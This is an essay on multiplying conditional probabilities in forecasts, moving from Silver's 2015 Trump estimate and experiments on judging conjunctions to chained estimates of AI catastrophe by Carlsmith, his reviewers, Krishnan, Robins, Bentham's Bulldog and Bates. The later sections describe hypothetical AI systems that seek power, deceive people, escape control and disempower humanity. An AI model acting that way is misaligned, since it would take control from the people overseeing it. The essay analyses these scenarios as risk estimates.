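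Yudkowsky assumed Silver knew that the probabilities had to be conditional. He thought the problem was that people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see one. In August 2015 it was easy to write "if Trump wins the early states" and then picture the same weak candidate as before. Yudkowsky cited no experiment for this claim, but it is plausible, and it means that knowing to use conditional probabilities may not be enough.

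The market price is only an approximate measure of Silver's error. By March, traders knew not only that Trump had survived four stages but also how large his victories were and which rivals remained. Silver needed an average over all the ways Trump might have survived, including narrow ones, and that average could have been well below 74%. Correcting only the last two stages would not have been enough to fix the forecast. Four stages at 50% each and 74% for the last two together give 4.6%. To reach 12%, the first four would have needed about 63% each.

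Another error is to leave out alternative routes. If an event can happen in several ways, each way is less likely than the event itself. Oliver and Billingham raised this problem in *Project Cyclops* in 1971, when discussing the evolution of intelligent life. The more steps biologists distinguish in the history of life on Earth, the smaller the product of the steps' probabilities, and the less likely life elsewhere seems. By the same reasoning, no particular person should exist. The exact combination of chromosomes a child gets from its parents has a probability of about one in 70 trillion, even before multiplying by the chance that the parents and all their ancestors met. But if those couples had not met, others would have, and there would still be people. Yudkowsky did not think missing routes had mattered much in Silver's forecast.

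The remaining error is a reluctance to give any stage a probability close to 1. The market price of 74% in March implied roughly a 90% chance of winning enough delegates and then an 80% chance of winning at the convention. Yudkowsky pointed out that without the market, those figures would have sounded overconfident, especially to people who have read that their 90% predictions come true less than 90% of the time. If ten steps each have a true probability of 98%, all ten happen 82% of the time. Someone who gives each step only 90%, thinking it immodest to go higher, will get 35%, so caution about each step leads them to conclude wrongly that the event probably won't happen.

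This reluctance also lets an estimator lower the answer by adding stages. If an event with a probability of 90% is divided into three equally likely steps, each step must have a probability of about 97%. Someone who estimates each step separately at 90% ends up with 73% for the same event. Yudkowsky warned that a sceptic who wants a low number will be tempted to keep dividing the event into more steps.

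### Replies to the objection

The chain rule is a theorem, so no example can refute it. If Silver's answer was wrong, at least one of his six probabilities was wrong, or some stage was not required. Several readers of Yudkowsky's post therefore disliked the word "fallacy", which leaves unclear whether the mistake is dividing an event into stages at all or only doing it badly. But Yudkowsky went on to say that he had never used this style of reasoning and did not recommend it. The chain rule can't settle whether he was right, because his claim is about what people do in practice.

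His other example was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work, meaning that people frozen after death would someday be revived. Yudkowsky called it "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that each of his probabilities had been conditional on everything before it going well, as stated in a footnote. For instance, he had given a low probability to the risk that simulating a revived person's brain would cost too much, because a world that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He had left out alternative routes because he could find none that mattered; physical revival without a simulation seemed to him less than 0.1% likely. He also said that he had wanted cryonics to work, rather than setting out to get a low number, and had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign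 up.

Kaufman admitted one of the errors. His first version included so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, and he later cut them. He also agreed that it is hard to imagine several surprising successes and fully absorb what they would mean. One of Yudkowsky's readers explained why this might still matter. Kaufman's figures gave about a 3% chance that someone would be frozen and kept frozen successfully. If that happened, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would improve the chances at nearly every later step. With around thirty steps, no one is likely to make all these adjustments properly.

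Kaufman replied more generally that two examples cannot show whether a method tends to help or hurt. A forecaster who gives 2% to each of fifty unrelated events should expect one of them to happen. Trump's victory is six times as likely under a forecast of 12% as under one of 2%. That is a good reason to prefer the higher figure for Trump, but only a weak reason to distrust chains about other subjects. Silver's forecast is also famous because it failed, while few people remember a chain that gave a low probability to something that then did not happen.

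Kaufman offered the conversion funnel, which businesses use to predict sales, as a case where the method works. If 5% of the people who see an advertisement click on it, 20% of those put something in a basket, and half of those pay, then 0.5% of viewers become customers. Kaufman thought such estimates do much better than a direct guess. But a business can measure each rate among people who have already passed the earlier steps, so it gets its conditional probabilities from data, while Silver had to imagine his. A commenter on Kaufman's post gave an example closer to Silver's situation. The commenter had taken part in a forecasting tournament and recalled that its top forecasters broke questions down like this all the time.

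### Shared assumptions and missed routes

A chain might come out too low for several reasons. Missed routes are the easiest to explain, but shared assumptions can cause much larger errors. If the stages cover nine tenths of the ways an event could happen, leaving out the rest makes the estimate only a tenth too low. In the mixed jar example, ignoring the shared fact makes the estimate a quarter of what it should be.

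Trump could hardly have avoided most of Silver's stages, since a nominee has to get through the voting. The endgame was an exception, because a candidate with enough delegates faces no real contest at the convention. If Silver had treated that stage as certain, his forecast would have doubled to 3%, still far below 12%.

A single assumption could have lowered all six of Silver's probabilities. Political scientists had argued, notably in *The Party Decides*, that party leaders largely determine who wins a nomination, which implied that Trump would struggle at every stage. But if party leaders had failed to stop him by March, the theory was probably wrong that year, and there was much less reason to expect them to stop him in June. Wang thought Silver relied too heavily on this kind of political science, and noticed that its indicators contradicted each other in 2016.

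The same thing can happen even when the reasons behind each stage have nothing in common. An investor who bets against the market on three unrelated companies and loses each time should hesitate before betting on a fourth, however good the new reasons seem. The losses are evidence that other people judge these things better. Silver's first four stages were a similar series of bets. If Trump passed all four, the people who had expected him to would have been right four times, and their opinion about the fifth would deserve more weight. Forecasters can find this hard to allow for, because they have to give weight to a view without knowing what is right about it.

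Shared assumptions do not always make a chained estimate too low, because success at one stage can make the next one harder. A candidate who wins early votes by attacking his party, for example, may unite it against him. Whether chained estimates are usually too low depends on how often this happens and how well people allow for it, and Yudkowsky's two examples cannot settle either question.

### Experiments on joint probabilities

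People also make the opposite mistake of not multiplying when they should. Suppose a burglar has a 90% chance of opening each of ten locks on a safe. The chance of opening all ten is 35% if the locks are independent, but most people reportedly guess much higher.

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between a gamble on one simple event and a gamble on a series of such events. The choices suggested that people judge a series by the probability of its individual events, so they overestimate the chance that all of them will happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will. For example, the chance of drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red is 48%, slightly worse than a coin toss, but it seems higher because each draw has a 90% chance.

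A high guess about the safe may be partly sensible. Anyone who watches a burglar open nine locks will conclude that the burglar is very good. The locks are then not independent, just as flips of a coin with an unknown bias are not independent. In ordinary life people seldom know the skill of the person they are watching, so their intuition may allow for this dependence, which simple multiplication leaves out.

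That excuse does not apply to the experiment in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013). In it, 29 students in Basel saw samples of marbles from five boxes, each with a different mixture of solid and striped marbles. They then estimated the chance of drawing a particular marble from one box, and of drawing a particular pair from two different boxes. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of a bonus. The draws were independent, so multiplying was correct. The students overestimated single marbles by only 3 percentage points on average, but pairs by 18. About half of their answers for pairs were higher than their answer for one of the two marbles alone, although a pair cannot be more likely than either of its marbles. After a second round of samples they ranked the pairs more accurately, but still overestimated them by 17 points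 on average.

Nilsson and his colleagues think most people take a weighted average of the two probabilities, with more weight on the lower one. With a weight of 0.8 on the lower figure, chances of 50% and 80% combine to 56%, whereas their product is 40%. In a second experiment, the students' estimates improved when they could see reminders of the single probabilities. In *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* (1981), Beyth-Marom looked at a wider range of cases, including unique events and events that cause one another, and concluded that people use different strategies in different situations.

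These results are a good argument for multiplying explicitly when the parts are known. They do not contradict Yudkowsky, who objects to the numbers people multiply. Someone can overestimate the probability of a whole series and still give conditional probabilities that are too low when asked about each step in turn.

### The effect of listing the stages

Dividing an event into parts can change how likely it seems. According to Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994), people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so they can give different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event. Listing the ways an event could happen makes it seem more likely, and listing the ways it could fail to happen makes it seem less likely.

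Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested this on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. The doctors read about a young woman with abdominal pain and estimated the probabilities of possible diagnoses, which had to add up to 100%. Half of them saw two named diagnoses and "none of the above", to which they gave 50% on average. The other half saw a longer list with three more diagnoses. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these covered the same illnesses as "none of the above" on the short list. The estimate for gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

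In Tel Aviv, 52 expert physicians read about a man who had suffered a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. Exactly one of these outcomes had to happen, but the average estimates added up to 164% instead of 100%. When 149 medical students in Toronto considered only two outcomes, that the patient would survive his hospital stay or die during it, the average estimates added up to 99%. So the doctors in Tel Aviv gave high estimates because they neglected the alternatives that nobody had spelled out, not simply because they exaggerated whatever they were asked about.

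The six stages of doom list six ways to fail, so on this theory they should make failure seem more likely than a plain question about the nomination would, even before anyone multiplies the probabilities. But the longer list isn't necessarily more misleading. Some of the Stanford doctors may have forgotten about appendicitis until they saw it on the page, and Redelmeier and colleagues recommend spelling out the alternatives to reduce overconfidence. Later research also found that listing unlikely examples can lower the judged probability of their category. These experiments show that the description affects people's estimates, but they don't show which description gives the better forecast.

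### When splitting an estimate helps

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) ran the most direct test of splitting, reported in *Judgmental Decomposition*. They recruited 280 people through a newspaper at the University of Oregon and collected 1,078 estimates of ten quantities. They randomly assigned people to either guess a quantity directly or estimate several factors that multiply to give it. The table shows the typical error as a ratio, so 2 means an answer twice or half the true value.

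| Quantity | True value | Direct guess | Split into factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
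| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six large quantities and worsened them for three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on the large quantities as roughly 20-fold, but that figure is the median difference between the two error ratios. Dividing one ratio by the other gives a median improvement of about fourfold.

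The people who split their estimates were still badly overconfident. They expected about 33% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, and only 9% were. For direct guesses, the figures were 39% and 11%.

The estimate of Argentine immigrants went wrong because its parts were no easier to judge than the whole, and their errors multiplied. MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that splitting an estimate into parts is worthwhile only if the quantity is extreme and very uncertain, and the parts are easier to estimate. The errors in the parts also should not all be in the same direction.

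Silver's forecast did not fit these conditions well. It was hardly easier to judge whether Trump would survive "heightened scrutiny" than whether he would win, and underestimating his appeal would have lowered the estimate for every stage. A probability of 2% or 12% is also not extreme in the way that four billion bushels is. The experiment tested estimates of quantities, not probabilities of single events, so it cannot show that a direct guess would have been better. But people are most likely to benefit from splitting an estimate when they have no idea how large the answer is, as with the number of civilisations in the Galaxy, and Silver's readers had at least some idea of the chances of a candidate leading in the polls.

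## AI catastrophe as a product of steps: Carlsmith's 2021 report and later versions

In April 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used a chain estimate for a question with no polls and no past cases. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* estimates the probability that by 2070 people will lose control of AI systems that then permanently take power from humanity. Carlsmith cited both Yudkowsky's objection to such chains and Kaufman's reply. He multiplied the probabilities of six steps and got about 5%.

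The estimate covers only one kind of disaster. It excludes, for example, people using AI to do harm and failures in which no AI system seeks power. Carlsmith uses "existential catastrophe" to mean, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, so it need not kill everyone.

### The six premises

The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, hacking and persuasion. These systems would also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining or losing power affects what they can achieve.

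| By 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some of those in use do seek power in this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
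| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

*AI Probability Trees*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, presents the same figures as a tree, which shows how the other 95% is divided. There is a 35% chance that nobody can build the systems by 2070, a 13% chance that people can but lack strong incentives to, and a 31% chance that safe systems turn out not to be much harder to build. The remaining 16% or so covers the cases in which things go wrong at first but humanity still avoids catastrophe.

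Carlsmith based the first figure on earlier research at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion, and invited readers to substitute their own estimate. His main doubt about the second premise was that collections of specialised systems might do the work without planning or understanding the world in the relevant way. He found the third premise harder to judge. It seemed very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, but the premise covers only the circumstances the system would actually meet, and training strongly against power-seeking might be enough for those.

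For the fourth premise, Carlsmith expected smaller failures to give some warning, but thought competition would push less careful developers to take the risk. The fifth involves a much bigger jump, from a trillion dollars of damage (about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina) to the loss of all human power, and the world might well react in time. He admitted he had not thought much about the sixth.

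The two premises at 40% can change the result most. Making either one certain would raise the result to nearly 13%, while making the first premise certain would raise it only to 7.9%.

### Carlsmith's case for and against the format

Carlsmith gave numbers because phrases like "significant risk" can mean almost anything, and because a reader who disagrees with the total can identify which step they disagree with. He did not think his premises were precise enough for a prediction market.

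Carlsmith also acknowledged that the three errors Yudkowsky described could make his estimate too low. A catastrophe could happen even if a premise is false, for instance if researchers build dangerous systems out of curiosity, even without strong incentives to do so. He thought such routes justified adding a percentage point or two.

But Carlsmith did not conclude that a direct guess would be better, since people answering a single question can overlook how many things have to happen. He also had reasons to suspect that his figure was too high. His scenario seemed to him like one very specific way the future might go, and such specific predictions are usually wrong. Most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues who already worried about AI.

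To test the effect of the number of steps, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. The 35% is the probability that alignment, meaning getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, is hard. It also covers worlds with weak incentives, so it fits the longer version only if he gave alignment about a 15% chance of being hard in those worlds. In other versions, he estimated the probability of each step going well and got about a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. This agreement is weak evidence that the format did not distort his estimates, because he deliberately made the versions consistent and doubted that the exercise did much to remove bias.

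Carlsmith's total ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high values for the premises. An average of 46% per premise gives about 1%, and an average of 86% gives about 40%. His own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. He also tried drawing the premises' values at random from ranges, but noted that this misses some of the correlations between premises. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, which Bates published in 2022, used the same approach and estimated about 1.6%.

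In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives only the new total, so readers cannot tell which premises he changed. Fairly small changes would have been enough to roughly double the original estimate. He could have raised each of the first five premises by about 15% of its value, for example from 65% to 75% and from 40% to 46%, or treated the first two as practically certain and left the others alone.

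In November 2025 Carlsmith announced that he was joining the AI company Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude (Carlsmith, 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). He still gave a double-digit probability that the technology such companies are building will destroy or disempower humanity. This estimate is looser and covers a broader danger, so it is not directly comparable with the product of the six steps.

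### Twelve reviewers

Twelve people, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters, reviewed the report and gave their own probabilities. Ten of them followed the six premises closely enough to compare:

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
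| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

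Of the other two reviewers, Nate Soares merged several steps and got more than 77%, and a second anonymous reviewer gave less than 0.001% but may have misread the last premise. The totals span more than six orders of magnitude. The middle two are 2% and 3.5%, while the mean is about 17%, and nearly all of that comes from the three highest totals.

Much of this range comes from two answers by the philosopher David Thorstad. He was sceptical that humanity would permanently lose power, and he wanted a better argument that AI systems with many different goals would seek power. If he had used Carlsmith's 40% for each of the third and fifth premises, his total would have been about 0.7%, more than 30,000 times higher.

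The same two premises matter most even without Thorstad. Each accounts for about a quarter of the variance in the logarithm of the total among the other eight reviewers who answered all six. The first premise accounts for a fifth, and the second premise for almost nothing. Ben Garfinkel thought it might be easy in practice to select for systems that don't seek power. Leopold Aschenbrenner expected people to be able to correct most failures, with help from other AI systems. Daniel Kokotajlo expected the opposite, because there are many ways the world might get no useful warning or respond badly to one.

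Two reviewers can also reach the same total for very different reasons. David Wallace and the anonymous reviewer in the table both gave 2%, but Wallace mainly doubted that the systems would exist by 2070, while the other reviewer was 90% sure they would and expected people to prevent serious damage. If someone built the systems tomorrow, Wallace's figures would imply a risk of 17%, and the anonymous reviewer's only 2.5%.

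### Answers that rise and fall together

Reviewers who were pessimistic about one premise tended to be pessimistic about others. If their answers to different premises were unrelated, the variance of the logarithm of the total would be close to the sum of the variances for the individual premises. Among the same eight reviewers, it is about twice that sum.

A forum writer compared the reviewers' answers to different premises and found that most of the correlations were positive. The writer suggested that people who expect sudden changes give high answers to both the third premise, on the difficulty of alignment, and the fifth, on the loss of human power. People who think that incentives usually outweigh caution may give high answers to the second and fourth. The result looked statistically significant, but the writer advised putting almost no trust in it, because all the correlations came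 from the same dozen or so reviewers and Soares's merged answers had to be split by guesswork.

The pattern suggests that a general outlook influenced many of the answers, much as a single theory may have lowered all six of Silver's probabilities. It does not prove that any reviewer's conditional probabilities were wrong, since an optimist and a pessimist could both apply the chain rule correctly and still differ at every step. Kokotajlo, who worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, did not rely on multiplication alone. His six answers multiply to 44%, but he gave an overall estimate of 65%.

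### Krishnan's AI counterpart to Drake's equation

The essayist Rohit Krishnan modelled his own chain directly on Drake's. Krishnan, in *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it*, quoted Drake's account of turning a meeting agenda into a formula, and proposed what he called the Strange equation:

Scary AI = I × A1 × A2 × U1 × U2 × A3 × S × D × F

The nine factors are the probabilities that an AI has real intelligence (I), has goals of its own (A1), can act effectively in the world (A2), is uncontrollable (U1), has no rivals of its kind (U2), has an alien morality (A3), can improve itself (S), deceives people (D) and develops fast (F). Krishnan put in his own numbers and got a result much lower than Carlsmith's.

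Having nine factors makes a low result likely. If each is 50%, the product is 0.2%. Matching Carlsmith's 5% takes an average of 72% per factor, compared with 61% for his six. Several of the factors may also be unnecessary. Krishnan himself mentioned the argument that several AIs might coordinate, in which case a dangerous AI could have rivals of its kind. An AI that nobody could control might not need to deceive anyone.

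He assumed that the factors are independent, because an AI could be deceptive without being uncontrollable, or improve itself without developing fast. But traits that can occur separately can still be correlated, as height and weight are. He also said that people would naturally adjust each factor with the others in mind, which would make the factors conditional probabilities and the assumption of independence unnecessary. He was more worried about having too few factors, since a broad one like "intelligence" can hide several separate questions.

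Krishnan had initially thought concerns about AI safety seemed silly, but he wrote that merely listing the variables had made him "vastly more sympathetic" to those concerns. He found the list more persuasive than the product. Although he had repeatedly urged caution about the numbers, the first dozen responses from readers were all about the calculations.

The equation did not catch on. In a small play-money market on Manifold, *Which "Scary AI Equation" will become the most well-known equivalent*, traders gave Krishnan's version an 8% chance, an earlier one by the writer Jon Evans 6%, and a 70% chance that no such equation would become established. One commenter complained that both versions multiply conditions a catastrophe does not require, and thought Carlsmith's report divided the problem better.

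### Robins's 2.76%

Liron Shapira, host of the programme Doom Debates, argues that anyone who rejects his pessimism about AI must accept at least one of eleven claims, which he calls the Doom Train. In June 2025, Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, gave most of these claims a probability in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2025). He revised some of the figures in August 2026.

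| Claim | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI won't outperform humans at all important mental tasks by 2040 | 15% | 5% |
| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% |
| AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 1% |
| Intelligence brings moral goodness | 30% | 15% |
| People will stop a misaligned AI in time | 20% | 30% |
| AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50% | 25% |
| Aligning a superintelligent AI is a solvable problem | 20% | 20% |
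| Once people solve it, they will enjoy peace | 80% | 80% |
| A misaligned superintelligence will spare humanity | 1% | 1% |

His calculation is a tree with two routes to disaster. With the 2026 figures, the probability that an AI is misaligned and set on conquest is 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 51%. Disaster by this route also requires the AI to be capable enough, escape human control and not spare humanity, which lowers the probability to 34.6%. In the other 49% of cases, things still go badly 20% of the time, which adds 9.8%. Multiplying the sum by the 95% chance that advanced AI arrives by 2040 gives 42.2%, which matches his result. The same arithmetic with the 2025 figures gives 30.7%, close to the 30.6% he published that year.

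Robins thought 30.6% was too high, so he multiplied it by three more numbers. He used 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, 0.2 because forecasters with excellent records gave much lower estimates, and 0.6 because AI developers and officials did not seem alarmed. The result was 2.76%.

Robins called these numbers Bayes factors, but a Bayes factor multiplies odds, not a probability. Applied correctly, they would have given 3.8%. More seriously, as a reader pointed out, the three numbers multiply to 0.09, so the final answer could not exceed 9% whatever Robins believed about the claims. He had expected a figure between 1% and 5% before he started, and warned readers that this might be a sign of confirmation bias.

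In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, Shapira describes a debate over the same claims in which Robins raised his estimate from 3% to 8%.

By August 2026, Robins had raised his estimate to 17.42%. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) called his earlier adjustment "completely wrong". He gave the old results as 37.5% before adjustment and 3.38% after it, which is what his 2025 figures produce if the chance that AI won't try to conquer the universe is 25% instead of 50%. He replaced the three multipliers with a weighted average, giving 60% of the weight to the forecasters' 0.88% and 40% to his own 42.22%, and admitted that these weights were largely arbitrary. Applied to the old 37.5%, the new method would have given 15.5%. So only about two percentage points of the fivefold increase came from a year of news about AI, and the rest came from changing how he adjusted the chain.

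### Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6%

The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reached a similar figure when reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. He listed five things that could prevent a catastrophe, with a probability for each on the assumption that the earlier ones had failed:

| What could prevent a catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that it fails |
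|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent AI agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 30% |
| Better alignment methods solve the problem | 70% | 30% |
| People see a near miss and shut the AI down | 60% | 40% |
| The AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 80% |

The chances of failure multiply to 2.6%. Bentham's Bulldog used this figure to argue against the near-certainty of the book's authors, but he did not find it reassuring. He thought it meant people were more likely to die from misaligned AI than in a car accident, and he wanted the world to do much more to reduce the danger. He put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment from other uses of AI at about 8%, which is not included in the 2.6%. One reader compared the 2.6% to rolling a 40-sided die on which one side kills everybody, and thought no sane person would roll it.

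Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, accused Bentham's Bulldog of the multiple-stage fallacy. Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated this objection, arguing that his probabilities were explicitly conditional and that people also make the opposite mistake of not multiplying enough. Harms answered that stating the condition is not the same as fully imagining it.

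The second and third rows show why this could matter. Bentham's Bulldog gave ordinary training and better methods the same 70% chance of success. But if ordinary training fails to make AI safe, alignment is probably harder than he expected, which is a reason to lower the chance that better methods will succeed. Lowering that chance alone to 40% would double his total to 5.2%.

Harms objected most strongly to a remark that taking an outside view of each step leaves considerable uncertainty about many of them. He imagined someone who divides the next century into years and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving AI in each, because that sounds reasonable for a year nobody knows much about. Multiplying these chances gives a 63% chance of disaster over the century. Modest-sounding figures can produce a high estimate of risk just as easily as a low one, depending on whether the steps lead to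 disaster or to survival.

He also named routes that the five steps leave out. One dangerous AI might be enough even if nearly all the others are safe, and people might gradually lose power without any AI attacking them. The wording of the steps was also ambiguous. Harms read the second step as referring to one training method that relies on human feedback, and later conceded that much of his criticism might fail if Bentham's Bulldog had meant current methods in general.

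### How these chains compare with Drake's equation

| Estimate | What people can measure | What rests on judgement | What the author used it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | Star formation, planets and, in part, their suitability for life | Life, intelligence, technology and lifetime | To set an agenda and find out how many civilisations there might be |
| Carlsmith | AI abilities, spending on AI and, after the event, damage | Difficulty of alignment, human response and value of the outcome | To locate disagreements and argue that the risk is substantial |
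| Krishnan | Some abilities, such as planning and acting in the world | Uniqueness, morality and control | To organise a debate he had found unconvincing |
| Robins | Progress in AI abilities | Nearly all the other claims, and the final adjustment | To explain his own view and invite others to do the same |
| Bentham's Bulldog | Behaviour of present AI systems | Whether safety methods will work on much more capable ones | To argue against near-certain doom |

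Discoveries of planets around other stars have given part of Drake's equation an empirical basis, as NASA's *Are We Alone in the Universe?* describes. The factors in an AI chain can't be measured that way, because nobody can survey thousands of worlds that developed advanced AI. Instead, people will find out over time whether each step happens, and a factor of 65% will become 1 or 0. If Carlsmith's first two premises came true and nothing else changed, the remaining four would multiply to 9.9%.

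Estimates of the AI factors also vary much less than estimates of Drake's most uncertain factors. Apart from Thorstad's two very low answers, nearly all the figures in the reviewers' table are between 10% and 98%, while estimates of how often life starts differ by dozens of orders of magnitude. Still, a few fairly small disagreements about the AI factors can change the total from 1% to 40%, which would matter to someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe.

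One of Krishnan's readers also pointed out that people can influence the factors in an AI chain. Astronomers' estimates do not change the number of civilisations in the Galaxy, but if governments and developers took a high estimate of AI risk seriously, they might test systems more carefully and respond faster to early failures. That would lower the probabilities of Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises and make the estimate out of date.

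## The 2018 method applied to AI risk in 2022

Sandberg and colleagues had shown that the expected number of civilisations can be high even when there is a good chance that the Galaxy is empty. In 2022 Alex Bates, a health economist who posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as Froolow, applied their method to AI. He estimated the chance that an out-of-control AI would cause a catastrophe at about 1.6%, and thought the true risk was more likely than not below 3%.

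Bates wrote the essay for a contest held by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that wanted to test its beliefs. The fund put the risk at 15% if people build advanced AI, and gave 3% as an example of a figure low enough to change its direction. Open Philanthropy later held a similar contest. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists the essay as one of two winners of a $25,000 third prize, out of 135 entries. Schukraft warns that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays and sometimes rewarded a clear case for a conclusion they rejected.

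### The survey and the simulated chains

Carlsmith's own figures did not fit the contest because he had estimated the risk by 2070, allowing for the chance that nobody builds the systems by then. The Future Fund wanted the risk at any later date, assuming that somebody does build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Bates therefore adapted the six premises and put them to 42 people from three websites whose readers often discuss AI risk. Fourteen of them described themselves as at least marginally expert.

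| Step, given the earlier ones | All 42 | The 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AI meets inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
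| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Overall risk, asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

All of these figures except the products are geometric means of odds, converted back into probabilities. The experts differed most from the whole group on the fifth step. Using the experts' figure for that step alone would raise the whole group's product from 18.7% to 24.9%, closing a little over half of the gap between the two products, though Bates thought the difference on that step explained almost all of it.

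Bates was open about the survey's flaws. Respondents understood "alignment" in different ways, and only some allowed for the chance that another disaster would come first. Each respondent could give only one number per step, although a few explained that their views were split between high and low values. Bates also changed answers of 0% to 1% and answers of 100% to 99%, because 0% and 100% can't be converted into usable odds. As a result, someone who wrote 99.9% counted as more certain than someone who wrote 100%.

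He then simulated 5,000 chains, picking a respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplying the answers. A chain could therefore combine one person's view of incentives with another person's view of alignment. Sandberg and colleagues had done the same with published values for Drake's factors. About half of the chains came out below 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or more. Their ordinary mean was 9.65%. The geometric mean of their odds was 1.6%, which Bates used as his headline figure.

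### One low factor

Bates's case rests on the fact that a high answer can make up for a low one in a sum but not in a product of probabilities, where no factor can be higher than 1. Six steps at 60% multiply to 4.7%. If four steps are at 60% and the fifth is at 10%, the product is already 1.3%, and certainty about the sixth step can't raise it. Bates compared this to a knockout tournament, in which one defeat eliminates even the best team, whereas in a league it could recover.

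A single low answer can make a chain's result very small, which is easy to overlook in a list of mostly high numbers. So when people disagree widely about several steps, most chains that combine different people's answers fall below the average of all such chains.

Bates checked that the method was not creating this pattern by itself. When he varied Carlsmith's original figures by no more than 1%, the results hardly spread. When he merged some steps, leaving four, the extremely low results disappeared but the geometric mean barely moved. He found a similar pattern with the experts' answers and with an adjusted version of the figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers, although only 35 to 40% of those chains came out below 3%.

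The headline figure, however, depended heavily on a few answers. At a reader's suggestion, Bates dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, and the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

### Why the astronomical result does not carry over

The Future Fund explained its probabilities as betting odds at which it would be roughly indifferent between betting for and against an event. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 3% or 33%. In 200 such situations, the 100 with the lower risk would produce three catastrophes on average, and the other 100 would produce 33. That makes 36 in 200, or 18%, the ordinary mean of the two risks. Anyone who bet on a different figure would lose money on average to someone who used 18%.

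The same holds for any spread of possibilities. If nobody knows the probability of a single event, the right probability for a bet is the average of the values it might have. For a chain whose factors are uncertain independently of one another, this average is easy to find:

average of (p1 × p2 × … × p6) = (average of p1) × (average of p2) × … × (average of p6)

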